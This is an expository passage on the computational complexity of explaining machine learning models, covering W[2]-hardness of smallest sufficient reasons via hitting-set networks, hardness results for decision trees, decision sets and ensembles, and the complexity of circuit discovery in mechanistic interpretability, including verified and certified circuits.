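Hitting Set is the problem of deciding whether some k elements include at least one member of every set in a given family. Dominating Set is the special case in which there is one set for each vertex of a graph, containing that vertex and its neighbours. The two problems are equivalent under parameterized reductions, and a problem is W[2]-hard if either one has such a reduction to it.

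The formal definitions of these classes use the problem of deciding whether setting exactly k inputs of a Boolean circuit to 1 can make it output 1. A gate is large if it has more than two inputs, and the weft of a circuit is the largest number of large gates on any path from an input to the output. A problem belongs to W[t] if it has a parameterized reduction to this circuit problem for circuits with weft at most t and depth below some constant.

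We can see the difference in a graph with vertices A, B and C and edges AB and BC. The chosen vertices are independent if

(¬a ∨ ¬b) ∧ (¬b ∨ ¬c)

is true, and they dominate the graph if

(a ∨ b) ∧ (a ∨ b ∨ c) ∧ (b ∨ c)

is true. In a larger graph, the clauses of the first formula still have two literals each, so only the final "and" is a large gate and the weft is 1. The clauses of the second formula grow with the number of neighbours. Each input then passes through a large "or" and a large "and", which makes the weft 2.

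The W hierarchy is the chain FPT ⊆ W[1] ⊆ W[2] ⊆ …, all inside XP. Theorists believe every step up the chain adds problems, but nobody has proved it. As Marx points out, the level does not matter if we only want to know whether a problem is FPT, since an FPT algorithm for a W[2]-hard problem would also give one for Clique.

### Hardness at a constant value

Clique and Hitting Set are in XP because we can try every set of k vertices or elements. A problem is para-NP-hard if it is NP-hard when the parameter is fixed at some constant value. For example, graph colouring parameterized by the number of colours is para-NP-hard because it is NP-hard with three colours. A para-NP-hard problem has no XP algorithm unless P = NP.

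Network verification is para-NP-hard in the number of hidden layers, because it is already NP-hard with one. Similar results hold for other model classes. For example, Refaeli and colleagues showed that finding a smallest sufficient reason for an additive model is Σ₂ᵖ-hard even when each of the model's functions depends on at most a constant number of features, so using that number as the parameter does not help.

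### A network whose explanations are hitting sets

With these definitions we can prove that explanation size is a poor parameter for neural networks. The proof starts with a family of m non-empty sets whose elements are numbered 1 to n. The network has one input feature per element and one hidden unit per set. Each hidden unit adds up the features in its set and outputs 1 if the total is at least 1. The output unit outputs 1 if all m hidden units do.

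For the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}, the network is:

- h₁ = step(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- h₂ = step(x₂ + x₃ − 1)
- h₃ = step(x₃ + x₄ − 1)
- output = step(h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 3)

On the all-ones input the network outputs 1, and we ask for the smallest sufficient reason. Suppose we fix the features in S at 1 and leave the rest free. No weight is negative, so the output is lowest when every free feature is 0, and we only need to check that case. There, a hidden unit outputs 1 exactly when its set contains a member of S. So S is a sufficient reason exactly when it hits every set.

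| Features fixed at 1 | Worst case | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 4 | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Features 2 and 3 form a smallest sufficient reason because no single element belongs to all three sets. Features 1 and 3 also form one, as do features 2 and 4.

The translation produces nm weights and leaves k unchanged, so it is a parameterized reduction. Finding a smallest sufficient reason is therefore W[2]-hard with explanation size as the parameter, even for networks with one hidden layer and weights of 0 and 1. The problem is also NP-hard for these networks, because the translation takes polynomial time and Hitting Set is NP-hard.

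For MLPs in general, the problem is already hard at k = 0, because deciding whether the empty set is a sufficient reason is coNP-complete. This rules out an FPT algorithm without using W[2]. But the argument relies on networks for which a proposed explanation is hard to check. In the hitting-set network, we can check one by running the network once with all free features at 0, so all the difficulty lies in choosing the features.

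The construction also needs hidden units with many inputs. If every set has at most *a* elements, the branching method for Vertex Cover also works for Hitting Set and explores at most *a*ᵏ branches. The sets in the example have two elements each, so it is an instance of Vertex Cover.

On the all-zeros input, the same network outputs 0, and changing the features in S to 1 flips the output exactly when S hits every set. Finding the smallest change that flips an MLP's output is therefore also W[2]-hard, with the number of changed features as the parameter. The problem is in XP for every MLP, but the reduction shows that it probably isn't fixed-parameter tractable.

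### Hard cases for trees and rules

Ordyniak and colleagues use a mirror image of this construction for single decision sets and lists, and a modified version of it for single decision trees. Their model outputs 1 when all the features in some set are 1, and they explain its output of 0 on the all-zeros input. A decision set can compute this function with one rule per set, such as "if x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, output 1". Fixing some features at 0 guarantees the output 0 exactly when it blocks every rule, that is, when the fixed features hit every set.

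A decision tree for this function can be very large, so the proof for trees uses a model that outputs 1 only if the features with value 1 are exactly the members of one of the sets. For the three sets above, the inputs that give 1 are (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), and a small tree can have one leaf for each. Fixing features at 0 guarantees the output 0 exactly when the fixed features hit every set, because if they miss a set, we can turn on exactly the features in that set and get the output 1. Finding a smallest sufficient reason is therefore W[2]-hard even for a single decision tree.

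They also prove a result about global explanations of trees. Finding the smallest set of feature values that guarantees a given output on every input with those values is W[1]-hard, but nobody knows whether it is NP-hard. The proof turns Multicoloured Clique into a tree with one check for each pair of colours. Extra features near the top of the tree determine which check an input reaches. If there were only a few of these features, a small explanation could fix them and make most of the checks unreachable, so the tree contains 2ᵏ copies of all the checks, with separate extra features for each copy. An explanation with k features must leave all the checks in at least one copy reachable, and it can guarantee the given output there only by fixing the features of a clique.

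The resulting tree has about k²·2ᵏ·n² nodes. A parameterized reduction is allowed enough time to build it, but a polynomial-time reduction is not, because 2ᵏ can exceed any polynomial in n when k grows with n. The proof therefore rules out a polynomial-time algorithm if FPT ≠ W[1], but P ≠ NP is not known to be enough.

Decision sets are harder to explain than decision trees, even though they look simpler. We can find the smallest input change that flips a single tree's output in polynomial time, but for a decision set or list this problem is W[2]-hard in the size of the change. Sufficient reasons are harder still. A decision set with three conditions per rule can represent any formula that joins three-literal terms by "or". The empty set is a sufficient reason for an output of 1 exactly when this formula is true under every assignment, and deciding that is coNP-complete. Limiting both the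 size of the explanation and the length of the rules therefore does not make the problem tractable.

Problems about tree ensembles can be hard even when there are only a few trees. Ordyniak and colleagues translate Multicoloured Clique into an ensemble by giving each vertex a feature. For each pair of colours, they add a tree that votes 1 only if exactly one vertex of each of the two colours is switched on and those two vertices are joined. They then add one fewer trees than there are pairs, all of which always vote 0. A majority for 1 requires every pair's tree to vote 1, so the ensemble outputs 1 only when the switched-on vertices form a clique with one vertex of each colour. With four colours there are 6 + 5 = 11 trees, however large the graph is.

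If the graph has no such clique, the ensemble always outputs 0, so explaining its output requires no features. Finding a sufficient reason is therefore coW[1]-hard in the number of trees, where "co" again means that the yes and no answers are swapped. The trees in this proof grow with the graph, but a different construction uses many trees with only two tests each, so limiting tree size does not help either.

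The table lists the main hard cases. "Irreducible" again means that nothing can be dropped from the explanation.

| Model | Explanation | Parameter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision tree | smallest sufficient reason | explanation size | W[2]-hard |
| One decision tree | smallest global, both kinds | explanation size | W[1]-hard |
| One decision set or list | smallest local contrastive | explanation size | W[2]-hard |
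| One decision set or list | irreducible, other three kinds | conditions per rule | coNP-hard at three |
| Ensemble of trees | irreducible, all four kinds | number of trees | W[1]-hard or coW[1]-hard |
| Ensemble of trees | irreducible, all four kinds | size of each tree | NP-hard or coNP-hard with two tests per tree |
| Ensemble of decision sets | irreducible, all four kinds | rules per set + conditions per rule | NP-hard or coNP-hard with one rule of two conditions |
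| Ensemble of decision sets or lists | smallest local contrastive | number of models + explanation size | W[1]-hard, even with two conditions per rule |

For any fixed number of decision lists, the branching algorithm is FPT in explanation size and the number of conditions per rule. The last row shows that it cannot remain FPT when the number of lists is also a parameter, unless FPT = W[1].

### Ranking networks by depth

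Barceló and colleagues used parameterized complexity to compare shallow MLPs with deep ones, which ordinary complexity classes do not separate. They studied the smallest change to an input that flips a network's output, with the size of the change as the parameter and the number of layers fixed.

They used classes written W(Maj)[t] instead of the standard classes W[t]. The definition is the same except that every gate in the circuit is a majority gate, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Units in a network add up their inputs and compare the total with a threshold, so majority gates resemble them more closely than "and" and "or" gates do. Majority gates can also compute "and" and "or". For example, a majority gate with ten ordinary inputs and ten more that are always 1 computes "or", since a single 1 among the ordinary inputs makes 11 of the 20 inputs 1.

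The theorem covers networks whose weights and biases have at most O(log n) digits, where n is the number of units. For every t, the problem for networks with 3t + 3 layers is W(Maj)[t]-hard and belongs to W(Maj)[3t + 7]. Barceló and colleagues prove hardness by compressing a majority circuit of weft t to depth 3t + 3 and simulating it with a network of that many layers. They prove membership by replacing the ReLU units with step units, and then the step units with majority gates, which adds a few layers.

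With t = 1, the problem for six-layer networks belongs to W(Maj)[10]. With t = 11, the problem for 36-layer networks is W(Maj)[11]-hard. If W(Maj)[11] is larger than W(Maj)[10], the 36-layer networks are harder to explain than the six-layer ones. In general, the theorem separates networks with L layers from networks with 3L + 18 layers, where L is a multiple of 3 and at least 6.

This is weaker evidence that shallow networks are more interpretable than it may sound. The theorem does not separate six layers from twelve, and it depends on the unproven assumption that all the W(Maj) classes are different. Finding the smallest change is already W[2]-hard in the hitting-set network, which has only two layers, counting the output. The theorem ranks problems that are all probably not FPT, but at every fixed depth the problem is in XP, so the same brute-force search can solve it when k is small.

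### A few trees or a few linear models

Practitioners often regard decision trees and linear models as interpretable, and large ensembles of either as black boxes. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) asked how the difficulty of interpreting an ensemble depends on the number and size of its models. Their results cover majority and weighted votes, so they apply to random forests and boosted trees.

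Restricting an ensemble to constant-size models does not make any of the five questions easier. Keeping the number of models small helps for trees but not for linear models, as the table shows.

| Question | A few decision trees | A few linear models |
|---|---|---|
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | coW[1]-complete | coNP-complete with two models |
| Can changing at most d features flip the output? | W[1]-hard, in XP | NP-complete with two models |
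| Is there a sufficient reason with at most d features? | NP-hard with one tree | Σ₂ᵖ-complete with five models |
| How many completions keep the output? | #W[1]-complete | #P-complete with one model |
| Exact SHAP, independent features | #W[1]-hard, in XP | #P-hard with one model |

The class #W[1] is the counting version of W[1], and its standard problem is to count the cliques of size k. Problems in #W[1] can also be solved in polynomial time for each fixed k.

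**Why two linear models are enough.** The proof starts from Subset Sum, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some of a list of numbers add up to an exact target. Take the numbers 3, 5 and 6 and the target 8, and build two perceptrons:

- step(3x₁ + 5x₂ + 6x₃ − 8), which votes 1 if the total is at least 8
- step(8 − 3x₁ − 5x₂ − 6x₃), which votes 1 if the total is at most 8

If both votes are needed for an output of 1, the ensemble outputs 1 only when the total is exactly 8, as with 3 + 5. With a target of 7, it would never output 1, because no selection adds up to 7. So it is NP-complete to decide whether any change to the all-zeros input can flip the output. Bassan and colleagues' proof for smallest sufficient reasons starts from a harder version of Subset Sum and uses five perceptrons.

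These proofs need large weights. If the weights are small whole numbers, a program can go through the features one at a time and record every pair of totals that the two perceptrons can reach. That makes it easy to check a sufficient reason or find the smallest change, and the same method works for any fixed number of models. But Bassan and colleagues show that if the number of linear models can grow, counting completions and computing SHAP scores are #P-hard even with small weights.

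**Why a few trees are easier.** An input reaches one leaf in each tree, and a combination of leaves is possible if no two of their paths require different values of the same feature. We can draw a graph with a vertex for each leaf, a colour for each tree, and an edge between leaves of different trees whose paths do not conflict. The possible combinations are exactly the cliques with one vertex of each colour. To check a proposed sufficient reason, we delete the leaves that contradict the fixed features and look for such a clique whose leaves' votes give the opposite output. Bassan and colleagues suggest using existing Clique heuristics on such problems.

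With k trees of at most m leaves each, there are at most mᵏ combinations, the same bound as for merging the trees into one. If m is constant, this gives an FPT algorithm, however many features there are. Three trees with 1,000 leaves each have a billion combinations, which a computer can search, but 30 trees with eight leaves each have about 10²⁷. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when explanations matter.

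Finding the smallest sufficient reason is the exception, because it is NP-hard even for a single tree. This is again a hitting-set problem, since a set of features is a sufficient reason exactly when it includes at least one feature from every set whose change can flip the output. In the network built from {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}, those three sets are the smallest ones that can flip the output on the all-ones input. For a fixed number of trees, a program can list all such irreducible sets in polynomial time and pass the list to a solver for NP problems, which finds the smallest hitting set. For five linear models, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, so under standard assumptions polynomially many calls to such a solver are not enough.

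## Finding circuits inside a network

A sufficient reason identifies the input features behind an output, but does not explain how the network gets from one to the other. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of that process. One of its main tasks is circuit discovery, the search for a small part of a network that accounts for a given behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues made the first systematic study of how hard this search is. They turned researchers' questions about circuits into formal problems about MLPs and found that most have no fast general algorithm unless P = NP, though a few more modest ones can be solved quickly.

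### How researchers look for circuits

A search starts with a behaviour and some inputs that show it, such as photographs of crocodiles that an image classifier labels correctly. Researchers choose which components to search over, such as single neurons (also called units), convolutional filters, attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between words), or the connections between any of these. A network with n components has 2ⁿ possible circuits, so trying them all is feasible only in tiny networks.

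A well-known automatic method, which Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, goes through the components one at a time. It deletes a component, runs the model on the chosen inputs, and makes the deletion permanent if the output barely changes. Other methods use gradients to estimate how much each connection matters and keep the connections with the highest estimates.

"Deleting" a component can mean several things. Zero ablation sets its output to 0. Critics object that 0 is arbitrary and that the component may never output it in normal use. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a dataset, and activation patching replaces it with the component's output from a run on a different input.

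All these methods are heuristics. Different methods often find different circuits for the same behaviour, and some circuits match the model on the inputs used in the search but not on others.

### The questions, stated exactly

For Adolfi and colleagues, a circuit C of an MLP M is a subset of M's neurons together with all the connections among them. C(x) is the output on input x when only those neurons are present, and M(x) is the output of the whole network. Three of their problems are:

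- **Sufficient circuit.** Given M, an input x and a number u, is there a circuit C with at most u neurons such that C(x) = M(x)?
- **Necessary circuit.** Given M, x and a number k, is there a set S of at most k neurons that shares at least one neuron with every circuit C for which C(x) = M(x)?
- **Circuit patching.** Given M, an input y, a set X of other inputs and a number k, is there a set C of at most k neurons with the following property? For every x in X, the network outputs M(y) when the neurons in C take their values from a run on y and the other neurons take theirs from a run on x.

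Recall the small network whose hidden unit h₁ produces the output 1 on the input (1, 1, 0). Together with the input and output neurons, h₁ is a sufficient circuit for that input. It is also a necessary circuit by itself. If the network had a second copy of h₁, either copy would be sufficient, and a necessary circuit would have to contain both. (The necessary-circuit problem makes sense only for hidden neurons, because every sufficient circuit contains the output neuron.)

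Sufficient circuits are useful mainly for describing a behaviour, while necessary circuits and patching are more useful for controlling it. Deleting a necessary circuit disables every sufficient circuit at once, however much redundancy the network has. Patching finds neurons that can steer the output. For example, if y is a sentence about the capital of France and X is a set of sentences about other capitals, the task is to find a few neurons that, when patched, make the model answer "Paris" to every sentence in X.

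Each problem has local and global variants. A local circuit has to work on one input or a given finite set of inputs, and a global circuit on every possible input. We can ask for a circuit of bounded size, for the smallest one, or for one of any size. A circuit is minimal if deleting any set of its neurons destroys the property in question. Like a minimal sufficient reason, a minimal circuit can be much larger than the smallest one.

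The table lists the main results. Clamping a neuron means fixing its output at a chosen value. The problem is still hard even when every parameter in the last column is small at the same time.

| Question | Local | Global | Parameters that do not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit with at most u neurons? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | network's depth, inputs, outputs, weights and biases; circuit's size, depth and width (W[1]-hard) |
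| How many such circuits are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard | the same (#W[1]-hard) |
| Is there a necessary circuit with at most k neurons? | NP-hard | NP-hard | depth, inputs, outputs, weights, k (W[1]-hard) |
| Can deleting at most k neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard | depth, inputs, outputs, weights, biases, k (W[1]-hard) |
| Can clamping at most k neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard | depth, outputs, weights, biases, k (W[1]-hard) |
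| Can patching at most k neurons produce the target output? | NP-complete | NP-hard | depth, outputs, weights, biases, k (W[2]-hard) |
| Does the output survive the deletion of any k neurons from a set H? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard | depth, inputs, outputs, weights, biases, k (coW[1]-hard) |
| Find a quasi-minimal sufficient or patched circuit | P | open | none needed |
| Find neurons that respond to one set of inputs but not to another | P | open | none needed |

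The problem in the last row is easy because a program only has to run the network on every input in both sets and compare each neuron's values with a threshold. Neuroscientists call such neurons "grandmother neurons" and have long looked for them.

Few parameters make the hard problems tractable. If a network has n neurons, a program can test all 2ⁿ circuits, so finding a sufficient circuit is FPT in n. It is also FPT in depth and width together, since their product bounds n. The number of circuits is about a million for 20 neurons and about 10³⁰ for 100. The robustness question is more practical because its local version is FPT in the size of H, so we can test every combination of 20 suspect neurons even if the rest of the network is very large.

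### A clique inside a network

The proof that finding a small sufficient circuit is hard starts from Clique. Given a graph and a number k, the translation builds a network with four layers:

1. The first layer has one input neuron.
2. The second has a neuron for each vertex, which copies the input.
3. The third has a neuron for each edge, which computes max(0, a + b − 1), where a and b are the values of the edge's two endpoints. It is active only if both endpoints are.
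4. The output neuron outputs 1 if at least k(k − 1)/2 edge neurons are active. This is the number of edges in a clique of size k.

On the input 1, every vertex and edge neuron is active, so the network outputs 1 if the graph has enough edges. If it has too few, there is no clique of size k, and the translation can return any fixed instance whose answer is no. The question is whether a circuit with at most k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 neurons also outputs 1. This limit allows just enough neurons for the edges and vertices of one clique of size k, the input and the output.

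In an example with k = 3, the graph has edges AB, AC, BC and CD. The network has ten neurons, the circuit may have eight, and the output needs three active edges.

| Vertices kept | Edges kept | Active edges | Neurons in circuit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | AB, AC, BC | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| A, B, C, D | AB, BC, CD | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| B, C, D | BC, CD | 2 | 7 | 0 |

Only the triangle gives the right output within the limit. In general, k(k − 1)/2 active edges need at least k vertices, and the limit allows no more than k. Since k vertices have that many edges between them only if every pair is joined, a small enough circuit exists exactly when the graph has a clique of size k.

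This is also a parameterized reduction. The network always has four layers, one input, one output and weights of 0 and 1, and its largest bias and the size of the circuit depend only on k. An algorithm that was fixed-parameter tractable in all these quantities together would solve Clique in FPT time. Keeping a network shallow therefore doesn't make its circuits easy to find. The network's width grows with the graph, so the proof doesn't cover networks that are both narrow and shallow.

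A similar network shows that it is hard to find a few neurons whose deletion changes the output. Each vertex neuron now has an inhibitor that keeps it at 0, so the network outputs 0. Deleting k inhibitors lets k vertex neurons turn on, and the output changes to 1 only if those vertices form a clique.

It is easy to prove that the local problem is in NP, because the certificate is the circuit itself and we can check it by running it on x. Adolfi and colleagues therefore suggest translating the problem into a logical formula and using satisfiability software, which often works well in practice and is better understood than circuit-search heuristics.

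### Circuits that must work on every input

A global circuit has no such simple check, because it has to match the network on all 2ⁿ inputs. The proof of Σ₂ᵖ-completeness uses formulas that join terms by "or" and are true under every assignment. For example, a ∨ ¬a ∨ (a ∧ b) is always true, and still is without its last term. Deciding whether at most k of the terms are enough to keep such a formula always true is Σ₂ᵖ-complete when each term has three literals.

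The translation gives each term a pair of neurons. An extra neuron makes a circuit fail on some input if it leaves out any neuron for a variable or its negation. A circuit can therefore be made smaller only by leaving out terms, so the smallest global circuit contains the smallest set of terms that is still always true.

Even checking a single deletion is hard in the global case. A 3-SAT formula can be turned into a network that outputs 1 exactly when the input makes the formula true, with one last hidden neuron carrying the result to the output. Deleting that neuron makes the output always 0, so the deletion changes the network's behaviour exactly when some input makes the formula true.

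Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, proved a corresponding theorem about inputs. If a Boolean circuit describes a fixed decision system, checking that we can remove one input without changing any decision is coNP-complete. His theorems don't cover internal components, but they help explain what makes circuits harder. When every combination of input values can occur, there is only one smallest set of inputs that preserves all decisions, as with global sufficient reasons. When some combinations cannot occur, several sets may work. For example, if two sensors always agree, we can keep either one. Choosing a set within a given size limit is then Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Neurons can replace each other in this way even when every input is possible, as the two copies of h₁ did.

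Simas also gives an example of how much the range of inputs can matter. A digit classifier takes 16 image blocks as input, each with four possible values. Eleven of the blocks are enough to reproduce all its predictions on 510 held-out inputs, but 15 are necessary to do so on all 4¹⁶ possible inputs.

Researchers call it an "interpretability illusion" when a simplified model matches the original in tests but behaves differently elsewhere. Adolfi and colleagues argue that the gap between NP and Σ₂ᵖ partly explains these illusions, since search methods can at best handle the local problem. The theorem shows that finding global circuits is harder in general. But a circuit tested only on a dataset could fail on other inputs even if both problems were easy, so the illusions are weak evidence for the gap.

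### Quasi-minimal circuits

In a minimal circuit, every neuron is a breaking point, meaning that the circuit stops working without it. Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit quasi-minimal if it works and we know at least one breaking point. They give a fast algorithm for finding one on a given input:

1. Put the neurons in any order. A heuristic can put those that seem least important first.
2. Deleting none of the neurons gives the right output, and deleting all of them gives a wrong one. These are the two ends of the search.
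3. Delete the neurons up to the midpoint between the two ends and run what is left. If the output is right, the midpoint replaces the "right" end. Otherwise it replaces the "wrong" end.
4. Repeat step 3 until the two ends differ by a single neuron. The circuit at the "right" end is the answer, and that neuron is its breaking point.

Each test halves the range, so a network with a million neurons needs about 20 tests. The search works even if the output switches between right and wrong many times along the order. The output is always right at one end of the range and wrong at the other, so there is at least one switch between them.

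Suppose we run the algorithm on the ten-neuron network built from the triangle and the extra edge CD, with an order that begins D, CD, AC, C, BC. Deleting all five leaves only one active edge, so the output is wrong. Deleting the first two leaves the triangle, and the output is right. Deleting the first three leaves two active edges, and the output is wrong. The algorithm returns the triangle, with AC as its breaking point. In this case, the circuit is the smallest possible.

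If the order begins with A, every test gives a wrong output, because at most two edges can be active without A. The algorithm then returns the whole network, with A as the breaking point, although D and CD are superfluous. A quasi-minimal circuit may therefore contain any number of useless neurons, and how small a circuit the algorithm finds depends on the order.

The same method finds quasi-minimal sets for patching. Adolfi and colleagues left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can always find a minimal sufficient circuit when there is no limit on the circuit's size.

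They suggest that Conmy and colleagues' method sometimes gives useful results because deleting components one at a time is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. This would also explain why its circuits often contain components that do nothing and why its performance varies with the task and settings.

### Approximate answers

Researchers might accept a circuit that is slightly too large, or a method that occasionally fails. Approximation algorithms guarantee a limit on the excess size or the chance of failure, and Adolfi and colleagues considered additive, multiplicative and probabilistic guarantees.

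An algorithm with **additive error** d finds a circuit with at most d neurons more than the smallest, where d is the same for every network. The hitting-set problem shows why such guarantees are usually impossible. The smallest set that hits {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4} has two elements, so the smallest hitting set for six copies of this family with no elements in common has 12. An algorithm with an additive error of 5 uses at most 17 elements, so it must use only two in at least one copy. With enough copies, an algorithm with any fixed additive error therefore solves at least one copy exactly. Finding a smallest necessary circuit is at least as hard as finding a smallest hitting set, so no polynomial-time algorithm has a constant additive error for it unless P = NP. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out additive guarantees for sufficient circuits, ablation, clamping and patching.

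A **multiplicative** error is a percentage of the smallest circuit's size. A polynomial-time approximation scheme contains, for every percentage above zero, a polynomial-time algorithm with at most that error, though the algorithms may become much slower as the percentage shrinks. Adolfi and colleagues proved that no such scheme exists for sufficient circuits, local or global, unless P = NP. Their proof encodes Vertex Cover so that a smallest circuit contains a smallest cover. It remains open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can always find a sufficient circuit at most twice as large as the smallest. For necessary circuits, they proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a size within any constant factor of the smallest, even a factor of 1,000, unless P = NP.

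**Probabilistic.** They considered three guarantees:

- The algorithm is always fast, and it is wrong on only a small number of instances of each size.
- The algorithm is always fast, and it makes random choices that lead to the right answer with high probability on every instance.
- The algorithm is always right, and it is fast with high probability.

They argue that none of these is possible for any of their hard problems, but they only sketch the proof, which relies on conjectures beyond P ≠ NP. The first guarantee is stricter than it sounds, because it limits the number of instances with wrong answers rather than their proportion.

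### From MLPs to transformers

All these theorems are about MLPs, but most current work on circuits studies transformers, which alternate attention layers with small MLPs. Adolfi and colleagues argue that their results are relevant to the search for neuron-level circuits in transformers because transformers contain MLPs.

The hardness result plausibly extends to transformers, but this has not been proved. A hardness result carries over to any class of models that includes the networks built in the proof. The clique network has two hidden layers, while the MLP in a standard transformer layer has one. A reduction would therefore have to spread the network over several transformer layers, switch off the attention between them, and account for the connections that carry each layer's input past it unchanged. Adolfi and colleagues don't give such a reduction.

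The theorems also address a slightly different problem from the one researchers usually study. Many studies search over attention heads or connections rather than neurons, and they accept a circuit if its output stays close to the model's. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI language model used in many circuit studies, has 144 attention heads. Researchers can delete these one at a time, but the heads form about 2 × 10⁴³ possible circuits. Adolfi and colleagues report that exact binary outputs, which some of their proofs use, are probably not an important source of the difficulty, because many of the problems are hard without them.

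The algorithm for quasi-minimal circuits only requires running the model with some components deleted, so it works for both neurons in an MLP and attention heads in a transformer. For 144 heads, it requires at most eight tests.

### Circuits with verified guarantees

A neural network verifier can check that a circuit matches a network across a limited region containing infinitely many inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) used one to find circuits with proven guarantees.

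Verifiers normally examine a single network, so Hadad and colleagues join the full network and a copy of the circuit into one network with a shared input. The verifier then searches the region for an input on which the two outputs differ by more than a tolerance δ. If no such input exists, the circuit is robust on that region. In a second version, the circuit and the full network receive different inputs, and the components outside the circuit take their values from the full network's run. This version tests whether the circuit still works when the rest of the network takes any values it can have on the region.

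Their search deletes components one at a time, like the method of Conmy and colleagues, but uses the verifier to check each deletion before making it permanent. They compared it with the same search using only sampled inputs. Each region contained all images that differ from a given image by at most a small amount at every pixel, and each circuit had to work throughout the regions around three images. The table gives average circuit sizes and times.

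| Task | Components in model | Sampled: circuit size | Sampled: robust circuits | Verified: circuit size | Verified: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering an aircraft on a taxiway (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |

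The sampled searches took less than half a second on average. The verified circuits were all robust by construction and only slightly larger than the sampled ones. But this result depends on the size of the region. For the digits, pixels could change by at most 0.01. When Hadad and colleagues raised the limit to 0.05, none of the sampled circuits was robust, while the verified circuits contained almost 29 of the network's 31 neurons on average and so explained very little.

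In tests of the second version, between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with ordinary zero or mean ablation were robust. The verified searches took between 3 and 90 minutes.

**How small the verified circuits are.** Hadad and colleagues distinguish four levels of minimality, which they illustrate with a toy network that has two binary inputs and six components: v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂ and v₆ = 0. The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network combines all six components with ⊕, and equal components cancel, so the output is x₂. The table gives a circuit at each level that also outputs x₂.

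| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | deleting some particular component breaks the circuit | all six, although v₆ is useless |
| Locally minimal | deleting any one component breaks it | v₁, v₂ and v₃, although v₂ and v₃ can go together |
| Subset-minimal | deleting any set of components breaks it | v₂ and v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | no smaller circuit works | v₁ |

The binary search for a quasi-minimal circuit takes a number of checks that is logarithmic in the number of components. A program can find a locally minimal circuit by going through the components repeatedly, deleting any it can, until it can delete no more. In the worst case, this takes a quadratic number of checks. Neither method guarantees a subset-minimal circuit.

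As with sets of features, a single pass of deletions is guaranteed to find a working circuit with no smaller working circuit inside it if the property is monotone, meaning that adding components never breaks a working circuit. Hadad and colleagues proved that their guarantees are monotone if the circuit must work for all values that the left-out components can take, including values that come from different inputs. These inputs must also cover the region on which the circuit has to match the network. Adding a component to the circuit then only restricts that component to values the guarantee already covered.

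Under the same conditions, finding the smallest circuit is a hitting-set problem, like finding a smallest sufficient reason. A blocking set is a set of components whose deletion breaks the full network, and the circuit must contain at least one component from every blocking set. Hadad and colleagues listed the blocking sets with up to three components for the digit network and used a solver to find the smallest set that includes a component from each. The size of this set is a lower bound on the size of any working circuit. In some runs the one-pass search found a circuit of exactly this size, so that circuit was the smallest possible.

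These experiments don't contradict the hardness theorems, because the networks are tiny. A network with 8 filters has only 256 possible circuits. Each check is an instance of the NP-complete verification problem, and the search on the CIFAR-10 network took about 41 seconds per filter. Hadad and colleagues note that the best verifiers can now handle some networks with millions of parameters, but that transformers are still a major challenge.

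### Circuits that survive changes to the dataset

Another worry is that a circuit may depend on the particular examples that researchers used to find it. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, developed a way to guarantee that small changes to these examples don't affect the circuit. It works with any method of circuit discovery:

1. Make 1,000 random versions of the dataset by dropping each example with probability p.
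2. Run the discovery method on each version.
3. Include a component if the method selects it in more than a share τ of the versions, and exclude it if the method rejects it in more than a share τ. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out of the circuit.

If r examples change, a random version that drops all of them is unaffected, and this happens with probability pʳ. The share of versions that include a given component can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ. The guarantee follows because a share that started above τ stays above one half as long as pʳ is at least 1.5 − τ. With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, as in the image experiments, one change can lower the share from 95% to 55% at worst. Two changes could lower it to 31%, so the guarantee covers only one added, removed or replaced image. Because the shares are estimated from 1,000 samples, the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

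Such a change can move a component's status from "include" to "abstain", so Anani and colleagues' claim that the status stays exactly the same is slightly too strong. Suppose the discovery method always selects a component unless one particular image is present. Adding that image lowers the component's share from 100% to 60%, which is below the 95% threshold, so the status becomes "abstain". It can't switch from "include" to "exclude", because the argument guarantees that most versions still select the component.

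The method scales much better than verification. Anani and colleagues reused computations across the 1,000 versions, which kept the total running time to about 2.4 times that of a single run of the discovery method. They tested it on GPT-2 Small (about 124 million parameters) and on image classifiers such as ResNet-101 (about 45 million). The table compares ordinary and certified circuits, each at the size where it is most accurate. Size is the share of components kept (filters for ResNet-101, connections for GPT-2 Small).

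| Model and task | Ordinary: size | Ordinary: accuracy | Certified: size | Certified: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, ImageNet photographs | 70% | 83% | 34% | 95% |
| ResNet-101, unusually difficult photographs | 40% | 60% | 34% | 94% |
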